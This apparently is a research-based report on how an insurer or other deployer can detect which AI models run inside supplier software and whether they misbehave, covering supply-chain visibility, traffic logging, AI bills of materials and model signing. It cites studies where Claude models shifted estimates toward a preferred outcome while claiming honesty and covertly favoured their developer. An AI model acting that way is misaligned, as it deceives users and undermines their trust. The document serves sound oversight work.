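# Detecting Misaligned Behavior in AI Models Embedded in Supplier Software

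## What a deployer can see of a model inside a supplier's product

A large language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to answer or continue the text it receives. Many organizations use one they did not choose, because software they bought for sorting mail, screening job applicants or handling insurance claims sends text to a model in the background. Like all software, an embedded model makes mistakes, but it may also show misaligned behavior, meaning it deceives its users or pursues a goal that its users and makers did not intend. Whether the buyer could notice such behavior depends first on what the buyer can see of the model.

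A supplier's product with an AI model inside usually involves four parties. A model developer trains the model. A host runs the model on its own computers and rents out access to it. A supplier builds a product around the model and sells it to a deployer, the organization that uses the product in its daily work. One company may fill several of these roles. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) points out that OpenAI develops the model behind ChatGPT, hosts it and provides the application.

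A hypothetical insurer handles 200,000 claims a year with software it bought from a supplier. For each claim, the software collects the claimant's form, the policy and the repair invoices, and sends them to a language model hosted by a cloud company. The model writes a summary and recommends an amount to pay. A claims handler reads both and decides. The insurer has a contract with the supplier, but not with the cloud company or anyone else further up the supply chain.

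Many real insurers are in a similar position to this fictional one. The European Union's insurance supervisor, EIOPA (2026), surveyed 347 insurers in 25 countries and found that nearly two-thirds already used generative AI, though most were still at the proof-of-concept stage. A further 23% planned to adopt it within three years, according to DLA Piper's *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance* (2026). The insurers relied heavily on outside providers, buying finished products or building on models that others had trained. Typical uses included extracting data from invoices and medical reports.

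### What each party adds

Training produces a long list of numbers, called weights, that determine how a model turns input into output. Whoever holds the weights can change them by training the model further on a smaller, specialized set of examples, which is called fine-tuning. The model developer, the supplier or a company in between may do this. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) describes a medical app whose maker fine-tunes another company's model on data from two hospitals. The paper compares the result to a blended soup, because nobody can easily work out from the finished model alone which contributor caused which behavior.

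The host then decides how to run the weights. It may quantize them, which means storing them at lower precision, for instance with 8 bits per number instead of 16. This saves memory and often speeds up the answers, but slightly changes what the model writes. Settings also affect the output, including the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the openly released Kimi models, traced many odd test scores to wrong settings. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* reports that the company then compared its own service with other hosts of the same models and found widespread differences.

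The supplier adds most of what makes the product a claims tool. It writes a system prompt, a standing set of instructions that the model receives before the user's text and that takes precedence over it. The product may also look up documents, such as policy terms, and add them to the model's input. It may give the model tools, which are functions the model can call, for example to check a repair price or open a payment. These additions can change the model's behavior a good deal without changing its weights.

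*Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the placement of demographic information affects a model's output. Six commercial models received the same information about a person's demographic group, either in the system prompt or in the user's message, across 50 groups. All six produced more biased descriptions when the information was in the system prompt. When the models ranked people for scarce resources, placing it there could also push the rankings further from the baseline. The paper's wider point is that model developers and suppliers each add instructions without seeing the other's, so in some supply chains no single party knows the full text that shapes an answer.

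Most providers keep their system prompts confidential and can change them at short notice, as *Prompt Governance?* (2026) describes. In April 2026 Anthropic added an instruction to its coding product, Claude Code, to make its answers less wordy. Combined with other prompt changes, the instruction made the code that Claude Code wrote worse, and Anthropic withdrew it four days later. The instruction was one of several changes behind complaints that Anthropic had been investigating since early March. Although Anthropic makes both the model and the product, its own use and tests did not reproduce the problems at first.

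A deployer cannot simply look up its supply chain. Hopkins and colleagues note that a party typically knows its direct suppliers, sometimes their suppliers, and rarely the whole network. In a survey cited by VentureBeat, 15% of 200 US security chiefs claimed full visibility into their software supply chains. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) presents the largest public map so far, which links about 9,700 organizations using more than 13,000 documents. The map relies on news articles, press releases and similar sources, so it leaves out private deals, probably including the contract between the insurer's supplier and its host.

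### Who sees what

Auditors distinguish several kinds of access to a model. Black-box access lets a person only send inputs and read outputs. White-box access also lets them inspect the model's weights and its internal activity as it runs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Bucknall, Chan and colleagues, 2024) adds "outside-the-box" access to information such as training methods, documentation and internal test results. The paper argues that white-box and outside-the-box access allow far more scrutiny than black-box access alone.

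The insurer has less than black-box access to the model because its staff can query only the supplier's product. They type into the product's forms, the software adds instructions they never see, and it then formats or shortens the model's answer before showing it to them.

The insurer may also be unable to see the model's written reasoning. Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and these steps (the "chain of thought") can give clues about how the model reached its answer. Model developers mostly withhold them. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Thinking*, customers never receive the raw text. They can get a summary written by a different model, but on the newest Claude models they get it only if they ask for it. OpenAI bills customers for reasoning but does not show them the raw text. In both cases the customer is the supplier, so the insurer sees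 at most what the supplier decides to pass on.

Hosts differ in what they keep. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, runs models from many developers. According to AWS's *Data protection*, it copies a developer's software into accounts the developer cannot access, so the developer cannot see logs, prompts or answers. For three recent Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, AWS normally stores prompts and answers for up to 30 days and may have people review them, because Anthropic makes human review a condition of access. For the older Claude Opus 4.8, AWS retains nothing, according to its *Data retention*. Whether the host has a record of a suspicious answer can therefore depend on which model the supplier rented.

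For a model with secret weights, running at a host that is separate from its developer, the usual division is roughly this:

| | Model developer | Host | Supplier | Deployer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Holds the original | Runs a copy | No | No |
| Written reasoning | Only from its own testing | Arises on its computers; its rules govern who may read it | A summary or nothing | Only what the supplier passes on |
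| Raw prompts | No | Pass through its systems | The parts it wrote or inserted, and the user's text | Only what its own staff entered |
| Logs | No | None, or a limited period, depending on the model | Whatever it chooses to keep | Whatever the product displays or exports |
| Outputs | No | Pass through its systems | Yes, as the model wrote them | Yes, as the product presents them |
| Later outcomes | Rarely | Rarely | If customers report them | Yes |

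Two other arrangements change some of the entries, though the deployer's column changes little in either. A developer that hosts its own model also receives the prompts and answers, although Stein and colleagues note that customers often expect it to keep them private. If the developer has published the weights, the supplier can run the model itself and then has both the weights and the raw reasoning. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* asks those who run its open model gpt-oss to include the raw reasoning in the response by default, which OpenAI does not offer for the models it hosts.

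The deployer has the advantage in the bottom row. Within months, the insurer knows which claimants appealed, which repairs cost more than the software had estimated, and where an ombudsman or a court overturned a decision. The model developer may know none of this, even after studying the model for a year. But outcomes arrive late as evidence, and they reflect the combined effects of the model, the system prompt, the inserted documents and the claims handler's judgment.

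### Three questions that need different evidence

If the insurer has doubts about the software, it may want to know which model is running, whether that is the model the supplier named, or how the model behaves. Identifying the model mostly means reading the supplier's documentation and its contracts with others, and sometimes examining the product's network traffic. Checking that it is the named model usually means comparing the product's answers with those from a trusted copy of that model, though proof from the host's hardware can also establish this. To learn how the model behaves, the insurer needs tests designed to provoke bad conduct, observation during use, or the outcomes in its own files, because the other evidence reveals little about behavior.

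Whether the software runs the model named in the contract is a separate question from whether the model it runs behaves well. The named model may mislead people, and an undisclosed, cheaper model may behave well.

The model's name is still useful. If the insurer knows that its software calls Claude Opus 4.8, it can look up what outside researchers have found about that model. Those findings apply only if the host really serves that model, and even then with some doubt, because the researchers did not use the supplier's system prompt.

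### Misaligned behavior and its look-alikes

Suppose the insurer notices that the software recommends too little for water damage in older buildings. At least four faults could produce the same low figures.

The simplest explanation is ordinary error. The model may misread old invoices, or the host may have a technical fault. In August and early September 2025, three bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure intermittently made Claude's answers worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* says the first reports were hard to distinguish from the usual complaints. Such errors serve no goal, so it would be odd to call them deception.

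The supplier may also have intended the low figures. If its system prompt tells the model to start from the bottom of the plausible range, the model is doing what the supplier asked. The insurer may find the instruction unfair, or even unlawful, but its complaint is then with the supplier. However, the insurer cannot read the system prompt, and a model told to give low figures can look the same from outside as one that does so unprompted.

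Model substitution is also a fault of the supplier or the host. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) defines it as covertly using a different model from the one advertised. The replacement may be a smaller model of the same family, a quantized or fine-tuned version, or another company's model. The supplier or host may do this to save money, or only to move requests off an overloaded machine. A smaller model might estimate water damage badly without being misaligned.

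Current models also show some forms of actual misaligned behavior. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, asked models to estimate how many spots there are on all living giraffes. According to the prompt, the user had a bet with a friend that would send money to a good or a bad cause, depending on whether the estimate was above or below a threshold. In one run, an estimate below 40 million would benefit the good cause. Claude Opus 4.6 started at 54 million, then lowered its estimate to 48 million, 41 million and finally 36 million. The summary of its reasoning contained repeated assurances that the number was honest.

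In a more realistic test, a user considering an investment asked how likely the AI bubble was to pop. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability when the investment was in Anthropic, its developer, than when it was in OpenAI, and it mostly did not disclose that the company had influenced its answer. GPT models did not favor OpenAI in this way. Betley and colleagues call this kind of undisclosed bias covert value leakage and count it as misalignment because it runs against what the user wants and is likely to mislead them. They add that the biases were often small and that they did not test models in high-stakes work.

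The bias appeared only when the researchers changed one detail of the prompt, ran both versions many times and compared the answers. If a claims model favored some claimants over others and gave a plausible reason each time, the insurer would find it just as hard to detect the bias from any single file.

### False alarms and misses

Any check on the model will sometimes be wrong. Its false positive rate is the share of sound cases it flags, and its false negative rate is the share of faulty cases it misses.

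Suppose misaligned behavior affects 200 of the insurer's 200,000 claims, and a monitoring program has a false positive rate of 1% and a false negative rate of 10%. The program catches 180 of the affected claims and misses 20. It also wrongly flags 1,998 of the 199,800 unaffected claims. About one in twelve of the 2,178 flagged claims is a real case, and someone at the insurer has to find out which. A stricter threshold would flag fewer claims but would usually miss more of the affected ones.

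The same two rates apply to a check on the whole product. In a test of whether the host serves the model it advertises, a false positive means accusing an honest host, and a false negative means missing a substitution. If the insurer ran such a test every week at a false positive rate of 5%, it should expect to make two or three false accusations a year against a host that never changed anything.

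## Finding out which models a product uses

Before the insurer can test the model in its claims software, it has to find out which model the software uses. There may be several, such as one that reads the invoices, another that writes the summary, and a fallback that takes over when the usual model is overloaded.

How much the insurer can find out on its own depends mostly on where the request to the model starts. Some products run on the customer's computers and contact the model from there, or include a model in their installed files. But much business software runs on the supplier's servers, and the customer's staff use it through a web browser. The insurer's network then carries only the traffic between the browser and the supplier, and the request to the model leaves from a data center the insurer has no access to. Merritt Baer, security chief of the AI security company Enkrypt AI, told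 VentureBeat that companies have really approved "an interface, not the underlying system".

Nobody seems to have measured how many companies could list their embedded models. In the January 2026 Panorays survey of US security chiefs, 15% claimed full visibility, up from 3% a year earlier, but that figure concerns software in general. VentureBeat also cites a BlackFog survey of 2,000 workers at companies with more than 500 employees, which found that 49% had adopted AI tools without their employer's approval. That figure concerns tools that staff picked up themselves, rather than models embedded in supplier software. Panorays sells software for assessing suppliers' security and BlackFog sells protection against data theft, so both profit if buyers worry about such figures.

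### Logging outgoing traffic

A company can send all its internet traffic through a gateway or proxy, a machine that forwards the traffic and logs it. Baer recommends using this log to record which services call a model, the address they call, and the kind of data they send. The traffic is normally encrypted, but the receiving server's address usually stays readable. If the claims software connects to an address belonging to Anthropic or OpenAI, the insurer learns who developed the model within a day.

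An address at a cloud company is weaker evidence. AWS offers models from many developers at the same addresses, so the log would show that the software called a model but not which one. To find out, the insurer has to read the requests. It can install its own security certificate on its computers, which lets the proxy decrypt each request, record it and encrypt it again. The request normally contains the model's name. It also contains the system prompt if the software adds it before the request leaves the insurer's network. However, some programs accept only particular certificates and stop working behind such a proxy. The log will also contain claimants' medical details, so it needs as much protection as the claims files.

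The log has to run for a while because a product may call one model only for the month-end report and a fallback model only during an outage.

None of this helps if the request starts on the supplier's servers. The log then lists connections to the supplier, which look much the same whether the product uses five models or none.

### Searching the installed files

If part of the product runs on the insurer's computers, the insurer can search the product's files. Model developers publish software packages for calling their models, and an inventory tool can list every package in an installation. A package is only a hint, because many toolkits include connectors to dozens of providers and the product may use just one. OpenAI's package also works with many other companies' models, because the hosts of those models have copied OpenAI's request format. Finding no such package proves little, because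 a program can call a model with an ordinary web request. Configuration files are often more useful, since they may contain both the model's name and the address where the product sends requests.

A model that runs on the device is harder to hide. Its file is large, from a few hundred megabytes to many gigabytes, and is usually in a common format such as safetensors, GGUF or ONNX. The start of the file, or a small file next to it, often gives the model's architecture and sometimes its name.

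For an openly released model, the insurer can also compute the file's cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if any part of the file changes. If it matches the hash of the published file, the weights are the same. This is the strongest identification any of these steps can give, though it does not show that the product loads that file. A mismatch is much weaker evidence, because fine-tuning, quantizing or even re-saving a model changes the hash. Suppliers can also encrypt the file. Some software licenses forbid taking the product apart, so the insurer's lawyers should read the license first.

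If a product runs in the browser, the web page's code is almost the only thing to search. It occasionally contains model names, for instance in a settings menu.

### Reading responses and error messages

A host normally returns the model's answer along with extra fields, such as the model's name and a request number in a format typical of the provider. If the supplier passes these fields on unedited, anyone at the insurer can read them with a web browser's developer tools.

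Most suppliers probably remove such fields from ordinary answers, but they may forget to remove them from error messages. The insurer can provoke some errors harmlessly, for example by uploading a document that is far too long. The error message may contain the provider's own wording, or a length limit that narrows down the candidates. A leaked model name revealed which model the coding-software company Cursor had used as the base for Composer 2.

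Unlike traffic logs, these clues can reach the insurer even when the request starts on the supplier's servers. But they are text that the supplier can rewrite, and a name such as "claims-model-3" may stand for any model. Asking the model is even less reliable, because it may give the name assigned in its system prompt or the name of another company's model whose output was in its training data.

### Reading lists of subprocessors

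Many suppliers publish a list of subprocessors, the companies they pass customers' personal data to. Under European Union data protection law, a supplier that handles personal data for a customer needs the customer's authorization to use a subprocessor. If the authorization is general, the supplier must announce changes. Insurance claims contain personal data, so the company that hosts the claims model should be on the list.

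A typical entry gives a company, a purpose and a country. If Anthropic or OpenAI is listed with a purpose like "AI features", the insurer has identified in ten minutes a model provider that a month of traffic logs might not show. If a web archive has older copies of the page, they also help to date the change.

But the entry rarely includes the model, let alone its version or the features that use it. If the supplier rents its model through AWS, the list may show only AWS, which may have been there for years because it stores the supplier's files. The insurer can look up the subprocessors' own lists, but those may have the same gap. And a supplier that runs an open model on its own servers doesn't pass the data to anyone, so the model won't appear on the list.

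### Cutting off one provider

A company can also find dependencies on an AI provider by cutting off access to it in a test. In Baer's "kill test", as VentureBeat describes it, the company disables its access key for one provider in a staging copy, a duplicate of the system that handles no real customers. It then watches for 48 hours and records what stops, what gets worse without warning, and what produces errors.

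The supplier usually holds the key, so the insurer cannot disable it. The insurer can instead block the provider's addresses at its own gateway, if the requests pass through there. If the summaries stop, the product depends on that provider. If they keep coming but read differently, a fallback model has probably taken over, and it may be one that no document mentions. If nothing changes, the product may not use the provider, may have a very similar fallback, or may reach the same model through a cloud company. Blocking the whole cloud company would not show which of these is true, because many other services would fail too. A two-day test is also too short to cover the month-end report.

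When the requests come from the supplier's servers, only the supplier can run this test. The insurer can ask the supplier to run it in the supplier's own staging system and share the results.

### Asking the supplier

According to Baer, a supplier should be able to say which models it relies on, where they run, and which fallbacks exist. She advises asking while relations are good, because a customer has less leverage once a provider has been cut off. The insurer should ask about each feature separately and request exact version names, since "we use Claude" could mean any of several models that behave quite differently. It also needs to know when a fallback takes over and whether the supplier will announce a change.

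The supplier can help most by logging the outgoing requests on its own servers, as the insurer does at its gateway, and sharing the addresses and model names. It can do this without revealing its system prompt. This provides much of the information that the other steps miss.

A supplier's written answer covers more than any of the technical steps, but it is limited to what the supplier knows. A supplier that bought its invoice reader from another company may never have asked which models it uses. The answer also goes out of date with the next update. An AI bill of materials puts such answers into a standard, machine-readable form, and a contract can require the supplier to keep them current.

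### The search for Claude in US defense systems

In 2026 the US Defense Department tried to remove Anthropic's Claude models from its own systems and from its contractors' work for it. Anthropic had refused to drop two contract limits on using the models for mass surveillance of Americans and in fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted to use the models for all lawful purposes. In early March it formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk.

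Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) explains that the designation rested on two laws, Section 3252 and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Section 3252 lets the defense secretary exclude a company from purchases for national security systems. The 2018 act also covers products and services with information technology embedded in them, so it could apply to a model several suppliers away.

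Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. On August 27, a federal judge in California set aside the designation under Section 3252 (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*). On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the 2018 act by two votes to one (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. Morse wrote on November 20 that the court would probably agree (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*).

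The deadline moved several times. A March 6 memo from the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, allowed 180 days to remove Anthropic's technology and also covered contractors' defense work. According to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*, only Davies could grant exceptions, and only for critical missions with no viable alternative. A nearly identical memo on April 2 restarted the 180 days, moving the deadline to September 29. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) adds that the Air Force didn't issue its own order until May 21. On July 9 the Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to find all use of Anthropic in their systems, report it within 23 days, by August 1, and remove it by September 1.

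It was unclear exactly what the contractors had to establish. The standard contract clause for the 2018 act requires contractors and all their subcontractors to make a "reasonable inquiry" into whether a banned product was used in the work, and to report it within three business days if it was. The clause defines a reasonable inquiry as a search of information the company already has, and does not require an audit. Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* (2026) noted in April that the government had not yet issued an exclusion order under that act, so it was debatable whether these duties applied at all.

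The government's lawyers had also told the California court that the Section 3252 designation would not stop a contractor from using Claude, under a general license, to write software for a national security system. The laboratory's request covered all use anywhere, so a company whose programmers wrote code with Claude could fall outside the designation and still have to report it.

Much of the search consisted of companies asking other companies. In April, General Atomics, a large maker of military drones, told its suppliers to review the memo, comply with it, and answer any inquiry quickly and accurately (*GA Supplier Notification Regarding Anthropic*, 2026). By July, Mayer Brown (2026) was seeing requests that varied widely. Some main contractors sent their subcontractors long questionnaires. Other letters had a simple checkbox for "does" or "does not" use Anthropic products, and at least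 one was worded so that a company could arguably tick either. The laboratory's contractors reported their findings through an online form.

This method depends on every company in the chain knowing its suppliers' suppliers. Breaking Defense points out that software companies subcontract and partner so much that a user may not realize an application relies on Anthropic. A contractor could honestly tick "does not" while a document tool it rents sends text to Claude from another company's servers.

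On September 10 Emil Michael, the Defense Department's research chief, said that about 90% of the work of moving classified systems off Anthropic's models was done. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) also quotes him as saying that everything involving Palantir, including its Maven intelligence platform, had switched months earlier. In October Shyam Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, said that Claude had "already been replaced", with no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*).

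These statements are about removal, and a department can remove a model only where it knows the model is running. Claude's role in Maven was well known. Small tools several contracts away from the department were harder to find, and the 90% figure for classified systems doesn't show how many of those the contractors missed. Yet the department was looking for only one developer's models and could threaten its contractors with the loss of their contracts, advantages the insurer lacks.

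## Bills of materials for AI models

The Defense Department's contractors had to ask their suppliers, one by one, whether a product contained Claude. With ordinary software, a customer can sometimes check what a product contains in a list it already has, called a software bill of materials, or SBOM. An SBOM lists the components in a program, the components inside those components, and so on. If researchers find a security hole in a component that reads PDF files, a company with SBOMs for its 300 products can search them and find the affected products within minutes, instead of writing to its suppliers and waiting for replies.

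The US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* with 17 partner agencies. It sets out the basic entries for each component, including its name, version, producer, license and cryptographic hash. A customer should be able to infer that if a component isn't on the list, its flaws don't affect the product. That inference is sound only if the list is complete, so CISA wants SBOM authors to mark every gap and state whether they lack the information or are withholding it.

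An AI bill of materials lists a product's models and datasets along with its other software components. If researchers reported that one version of a model skews its estimates in some situations, the insurer could find every product that contains that version, including products it had never thought of as AI. The insurer would still depend on someone else to discover the fault.

### The G7 minimum elements

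In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published *Software Bill of Materials for AI: Minimum Elements*. The cybersecurity agencies of Germany, Italy, France, Canada, the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan wrote it together with the European Commission. It lists 50 elements in seven clusters:

| Cluster | Elements | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | Who wrote the record, when and with which tool, and the author's digital signature |
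| System-level properties | 9 | The product's name, version and producer, its components, how data moves between them, and its intended area of use |
| Models | 13 | Each model's name, version, producer, description, hash, architecture, training methods and license |
| Datasets | 10 | The origin, content, sensitivity and license of the data |
| Infrastructure | 2 | The software and hardware that the system needs to run |
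| Security properties | 4 | Protective measures, certifications, and where to find known vulnerabilities |
| Key performance indicators | 2 | Security test results, and operating figures such as uptime |

Some of these elements would give the insurer information that its own search could not find. The list of system components should include every model in the product, even a fallback that runs only during outages. The data flow element covers outside services that the product calls. The insurer's traffic log does not record these calls when they start on the supplier's servers. The producer element can name several companies, so it can include one that fine-tuned someone else's model.

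The working group stresses that the elements are voluntary and create no legal requirements. *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, contrasts them with parallel obligations in the EU's AI Act, which will be binding once they take effect.

### Two file formats

The G7 list does not specify a format for the record. According to CISA, the software industry mostly uses two formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, and both now cover AI models.

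CycloneDX comes from OWASP, a software security nonprofit. Ecma International made version 1.7 a formal standard, *Standard ECMA-424*, in December 2025. CycloneDX's *AI Models and Model Cards* explains that a model appears in a bill of materials as a component of its own type, with a section for its "ancestors", the models it derives from. The entry can also contain a model card, a structured description of the model's purpose, data, test results and limitations. The card has room for ethical risks and possible harm to particular groups of people, mostly as free text.

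In April 2024, version 3.0 of SPDX, a Linux Foundation standard, added one profile for AI models and another for datasets. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2026) describes how a volunteer group considered 103 possible fields and kept 36. The group cared more about adoption than completeness, so only five of the AI profile's 20 fields are required. Known biases, limitations, training information and energy use are optional, but the conformance rules in SPDX's *AI* require every model to have exactly one concluded license.

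The choice of format probably matters little to the insurer, but what the supplier enters matters more. At least one commercial tool, described in JFrog's *Understanding ML-BOM in AI Catalog*, can export the same record in either format.

### A sample record for the claims software

Suppose the claims software uses two models. The supplier rents one through AWS to write the summaries and recommend payments. It made the other, which reads invoices, by fine-tuning an openly released model. A shortened record, with the computer code turned into a table, might look like this:

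| Field | Summary model | Invoice reader |
|---|---|---|
| Name and version | Claude Opus 4.8 | invoice-reader 2.3 |
| Producer | Anthropic | The supplier |
| Host | AWS | The supplier |
| Ancestor | Unknown | Gemma 3, by Google |
| Training data | Withheld by the producer | 40,000 repair invoices from 2023 to 2025 |
| Hash of the weights | Unknown | 9f3a…c17e |
| Test results | Link to the producer's report | Reads 98.1% of invoice totals correctly |
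| Intended use | Summarizing claims, recommending payments | Extracting amounts from invoices |
| Known limitations | May state false facts | Poor at reading handwriting |

The model's name and version are the most useful entries for someone worried about misaligned behavior, because they make it possible to look up published research on the model, such as Betley and colleagues' work on Claude Opus 4.8's bias toward Anthropic. Knowing the producer gives the insurer a further reason to look for bias toward that company, and knowing the host helps the insurer identify who might have logs.

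The ancestor field matters most for the invoice reader. A fine-tuned model may keep tendencies of the model it came from, so a report of bad behavior in Gemma 3 would be a reason to test the invoice reader as well. *Driving AI Transparency* (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026), a memo for the US think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, calls a model's lineage critical for tracing inherited characteristics. It adds that lineage becomes hard to document once a company has retrained a model heavily or merged several models.

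The training data entry is less helpful. If all 40,000 invoices came from one region, the insurer might expect more errors on invoices from elsewhere, but those would be ordinary errors rather than misalignment. For the summary model, the entry shows only that Anthropic withheld the information. This is common because many of the largest model developers treat their training data as a trade secret. Even a full description would seldom reveal an unintended goal, since nobody can reliably use a description of the data to predict what a model will learn.

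A hash could prove that two files are identical. The supplier never receives Claude's weights, so it can't compute their hash, and the G7 guidance tells authors to write "unknown" in that case. The supplier can compute the hash of its own invoice reader, but the insurer has no file to compare it with.

The test result measures average accuracy. If 1.9% of the test invoices came from small roofing firms and the invoice reader understated every one of them, it could still score 98.1%. The insurer would need separate results for different kinds of firms to notice this. CycloneDX lets suppliers report results for such "slices" of the data, but the supplier has to choose the right ones.

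The last two rows describe what the supplier planned and what it noticed. An unintended goal won't appear under intended use, and it will appear under limitations only if someone has already found it and decided to write it down.

### Behavior, fine-tuning and system prompts

Neither format has a field meant for deception or unintended goals. Before SPDX 3.0 came out, Rajbahadur and colleagues interviewed ten practitioners about what such a record should contain, and one request was for information about a model's behavior. The researchers match this request to four SPDX fields: test metrics, the decision threshold for a metric, explainability, and a safety risk assessment. SPDX's *safetyRiskAssessment* defines the last of these, which sounds the most relevant, as a risk category under the EU's method for general product safety. A model that misleads its users could be in the same category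 as one that doesn't.

CycloneDX's free-text fields allow more detail. A supplier that knew its model gives lower estimates when a claimant sounds unsure could report that there. The G7 group considered an element describing how much a system decides on its own, but left it out. Friedman and Leiserson accept that a bill of materials can show what a system consists of but can't fully capture its behavior at a particular moment.

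All three schemes can record fine-tuning. The G7 guidance recommends recording the predecessor model and the training methods, CycloneDX can list a model's ancestors, and SPDX has fields for training and data. The insurer would learn that the supplier had changed Gemma 3, and perhaps which invoices it had used, but not how the change affected the model's behavior. Google's published tests of Gemma 3 wouldn't show this either, because they cover the model before the supplier changed it.

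System prompts are a larger gap. None of the 50 G7 elements mentions them, and SPDX postponed its fields for configuration and deployment to version 3.1 because they were complex to capture. A supplier could tell the model to start from the bottom of the plausible range without changing any row of the sample record.

The supplier could narrow this gap without revealing the system prompt by listing the prompt's hash in the SBOM. CISA allows an SBOM to include configuration files that matter for security, and the supplier could treat the prompt as one. The insurer would then see that the prompt had changed, though not how, and could repeat its tests. This works only if the SBOM is updated often enough. CISA wants a new SBOM with every release but admits that online services change so often that this could overwhelm both sides. Anthropic withdrew its instruction for shorter answers in Claude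 Code after four days, so a quarterly SBOM would probably have missed it.

If a model can act as well as write, the insurer also needs to know what it may do without a person's approval. *AgentRiskBOM* (2026) compares bill-of-materials formats on 16 kinds of information about AI agents, such as their tool permissions and approval steps. The format for machine-learning models covers the equivalent of two, and the paper's own proposal covers 14. The categories are also the paper's own, so the gap might be smaller on someone else's list.

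Existing tools for producing these records have a similar problem. *AgentFlow* (2026) ran two of them on 100 agent programs. One produced 3,615 entries but no links between them, so a reader could see that a program contained a model and other parts but not how they were connected. The other found 141 components and 22 links, mostly between agents and models. In the claims software, such a tool might miss the link between the summary model and the function that opens a payment.

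### Checking the supplier's statement

A bill of materials is normally the supplier's own account of its product, so it will be wrong if the supplier is mistaken or dishonest. The author's digital signature, one of the G7 elements, proves who signed the record and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the summary model is Claude Opus 4.8.

The insurer can still compare a written record with other evidence. If the record lists no OpenAI model but the supplier's subprocessor page names OpenAI for "AI features", the insurer can ask why. Friedman and Leiserson also point out that a difference between the product and its bill of materials can be a breach of contract in itself. This gives the supplier a reason to be careful, but only if someone can discover the difference.

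Model signing makes some of the technical claims easier to check. The developer computes a hash of every file in the model and signs the list of hashes with a private key. Anyone who has the files, the signed list and the matching public key can confirm that the files are the ones the developer released. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) notes that NVIDIA already signs the models in its catalog in a shared format, OpenSSF Model Signing. Checking the signature when a server downloads a model is still a manual step.

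The insurer can't run this check because it never holds the files. The host or the supplier can run it and report the result, but then the insurer again has to trust what they report, unless the host's hardware also produces a signed statement of what it is running.

A signature also covers only the exact files the developer released. A supplier that quantizes or fine-tunes a model gets new files, and *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out that someone must measure and sign the model again. The largest models exceed a terabyte, which makes frequent checks slow with current methods.

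In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) studied this gap for quantized models. They examined the 200 most-downloaded collections in the GGUF format on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, and could assess 198. In all 198 cases, the publisher had not recorded enough for an outsider to repeat the quantization and get exactly the same file, partly because GGUF has no field for the computing environment that produced the file.

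Many of the files may still be reproducible. Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild files from four collections whose publishers had disclosed most of the inputs. Using only the published information, they could not reproduce any of the files in the most common 4-bit type. After they supplied a missing compiler setting and, for some models, the precision used for each part, they rebuilt seven of eight target files exactly on one common type of processor. Better records would therefore make this check practical for at least some open models.

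Liu and Tsai argue that a signature from the company that quantizes a model proves only where the file came from, because a company that had tampered with the model could still sign it validly. Rebuilding the file from the original weights and comparing the two would expose the tampering. It would not expose a fault already in the original weights, because the rebuilt file would contain the same fault and still match.

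In *TAIBOM* (Trusted AI Bill of Materials), Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues propose signing every stage. For the invoice reader, it would work roughly like this. One signed statement contains the hashes of the training invoices. A second links the new weights to those invoices and to the training code. A third links the finished system to the weights, its configuration and the software that runs it. Because each statement contains hashes from the stage before, anyone with access to the parts can trace the system back to its data and notice if someone has swapped a part. If the configuration included the system prompt, the chain would cover that too.

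TAIBOM assumes that data providers and signers are reliable, so Safronov and colleagues caution that "trusted" doesn't mean "secure". They have not yet worked out how to withdraw statements when a component is later found to be compromised. Their evaluation compares TAIBOM with other formats on four use cases, and they report no trial with commercial suppliers.

An unbroken chain would make it harder to hide a substituted model or a late change to the weights. It would help much less in detecting misaligned behavior that arose in training, because a model can learn an unwanted tendency from data that everyone handled honestly.

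### How complete real records are

*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) is the largest study of such records. It used an OWASP tool to generate the records for 97,940 public models with more than 100 downloads each. The tool collected what it could from each model's page, wrote a CycloneDX record and scored its completeness. The average score was 54 out of 100 and the highest was 68.7.

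The basic identifying fields were almost always full. The fields that might have helped with the insurer's worry were mostly empty:

| Field | Share of records |
|---|---|
| Name and version | 100% |
| Training or other datasets | 39.4% |
| Technical limitations | 16.7% |
| Safety risk assessment | 9.8% |
| Description with real content | 0.2% |
| Intended use | 0% |
| Test metrics | 0% |

Nearly every record had a description, but only 211 of the descriptions contained more than placeholder text. A customer who checks only that each field is filled in would miss the placeholders.

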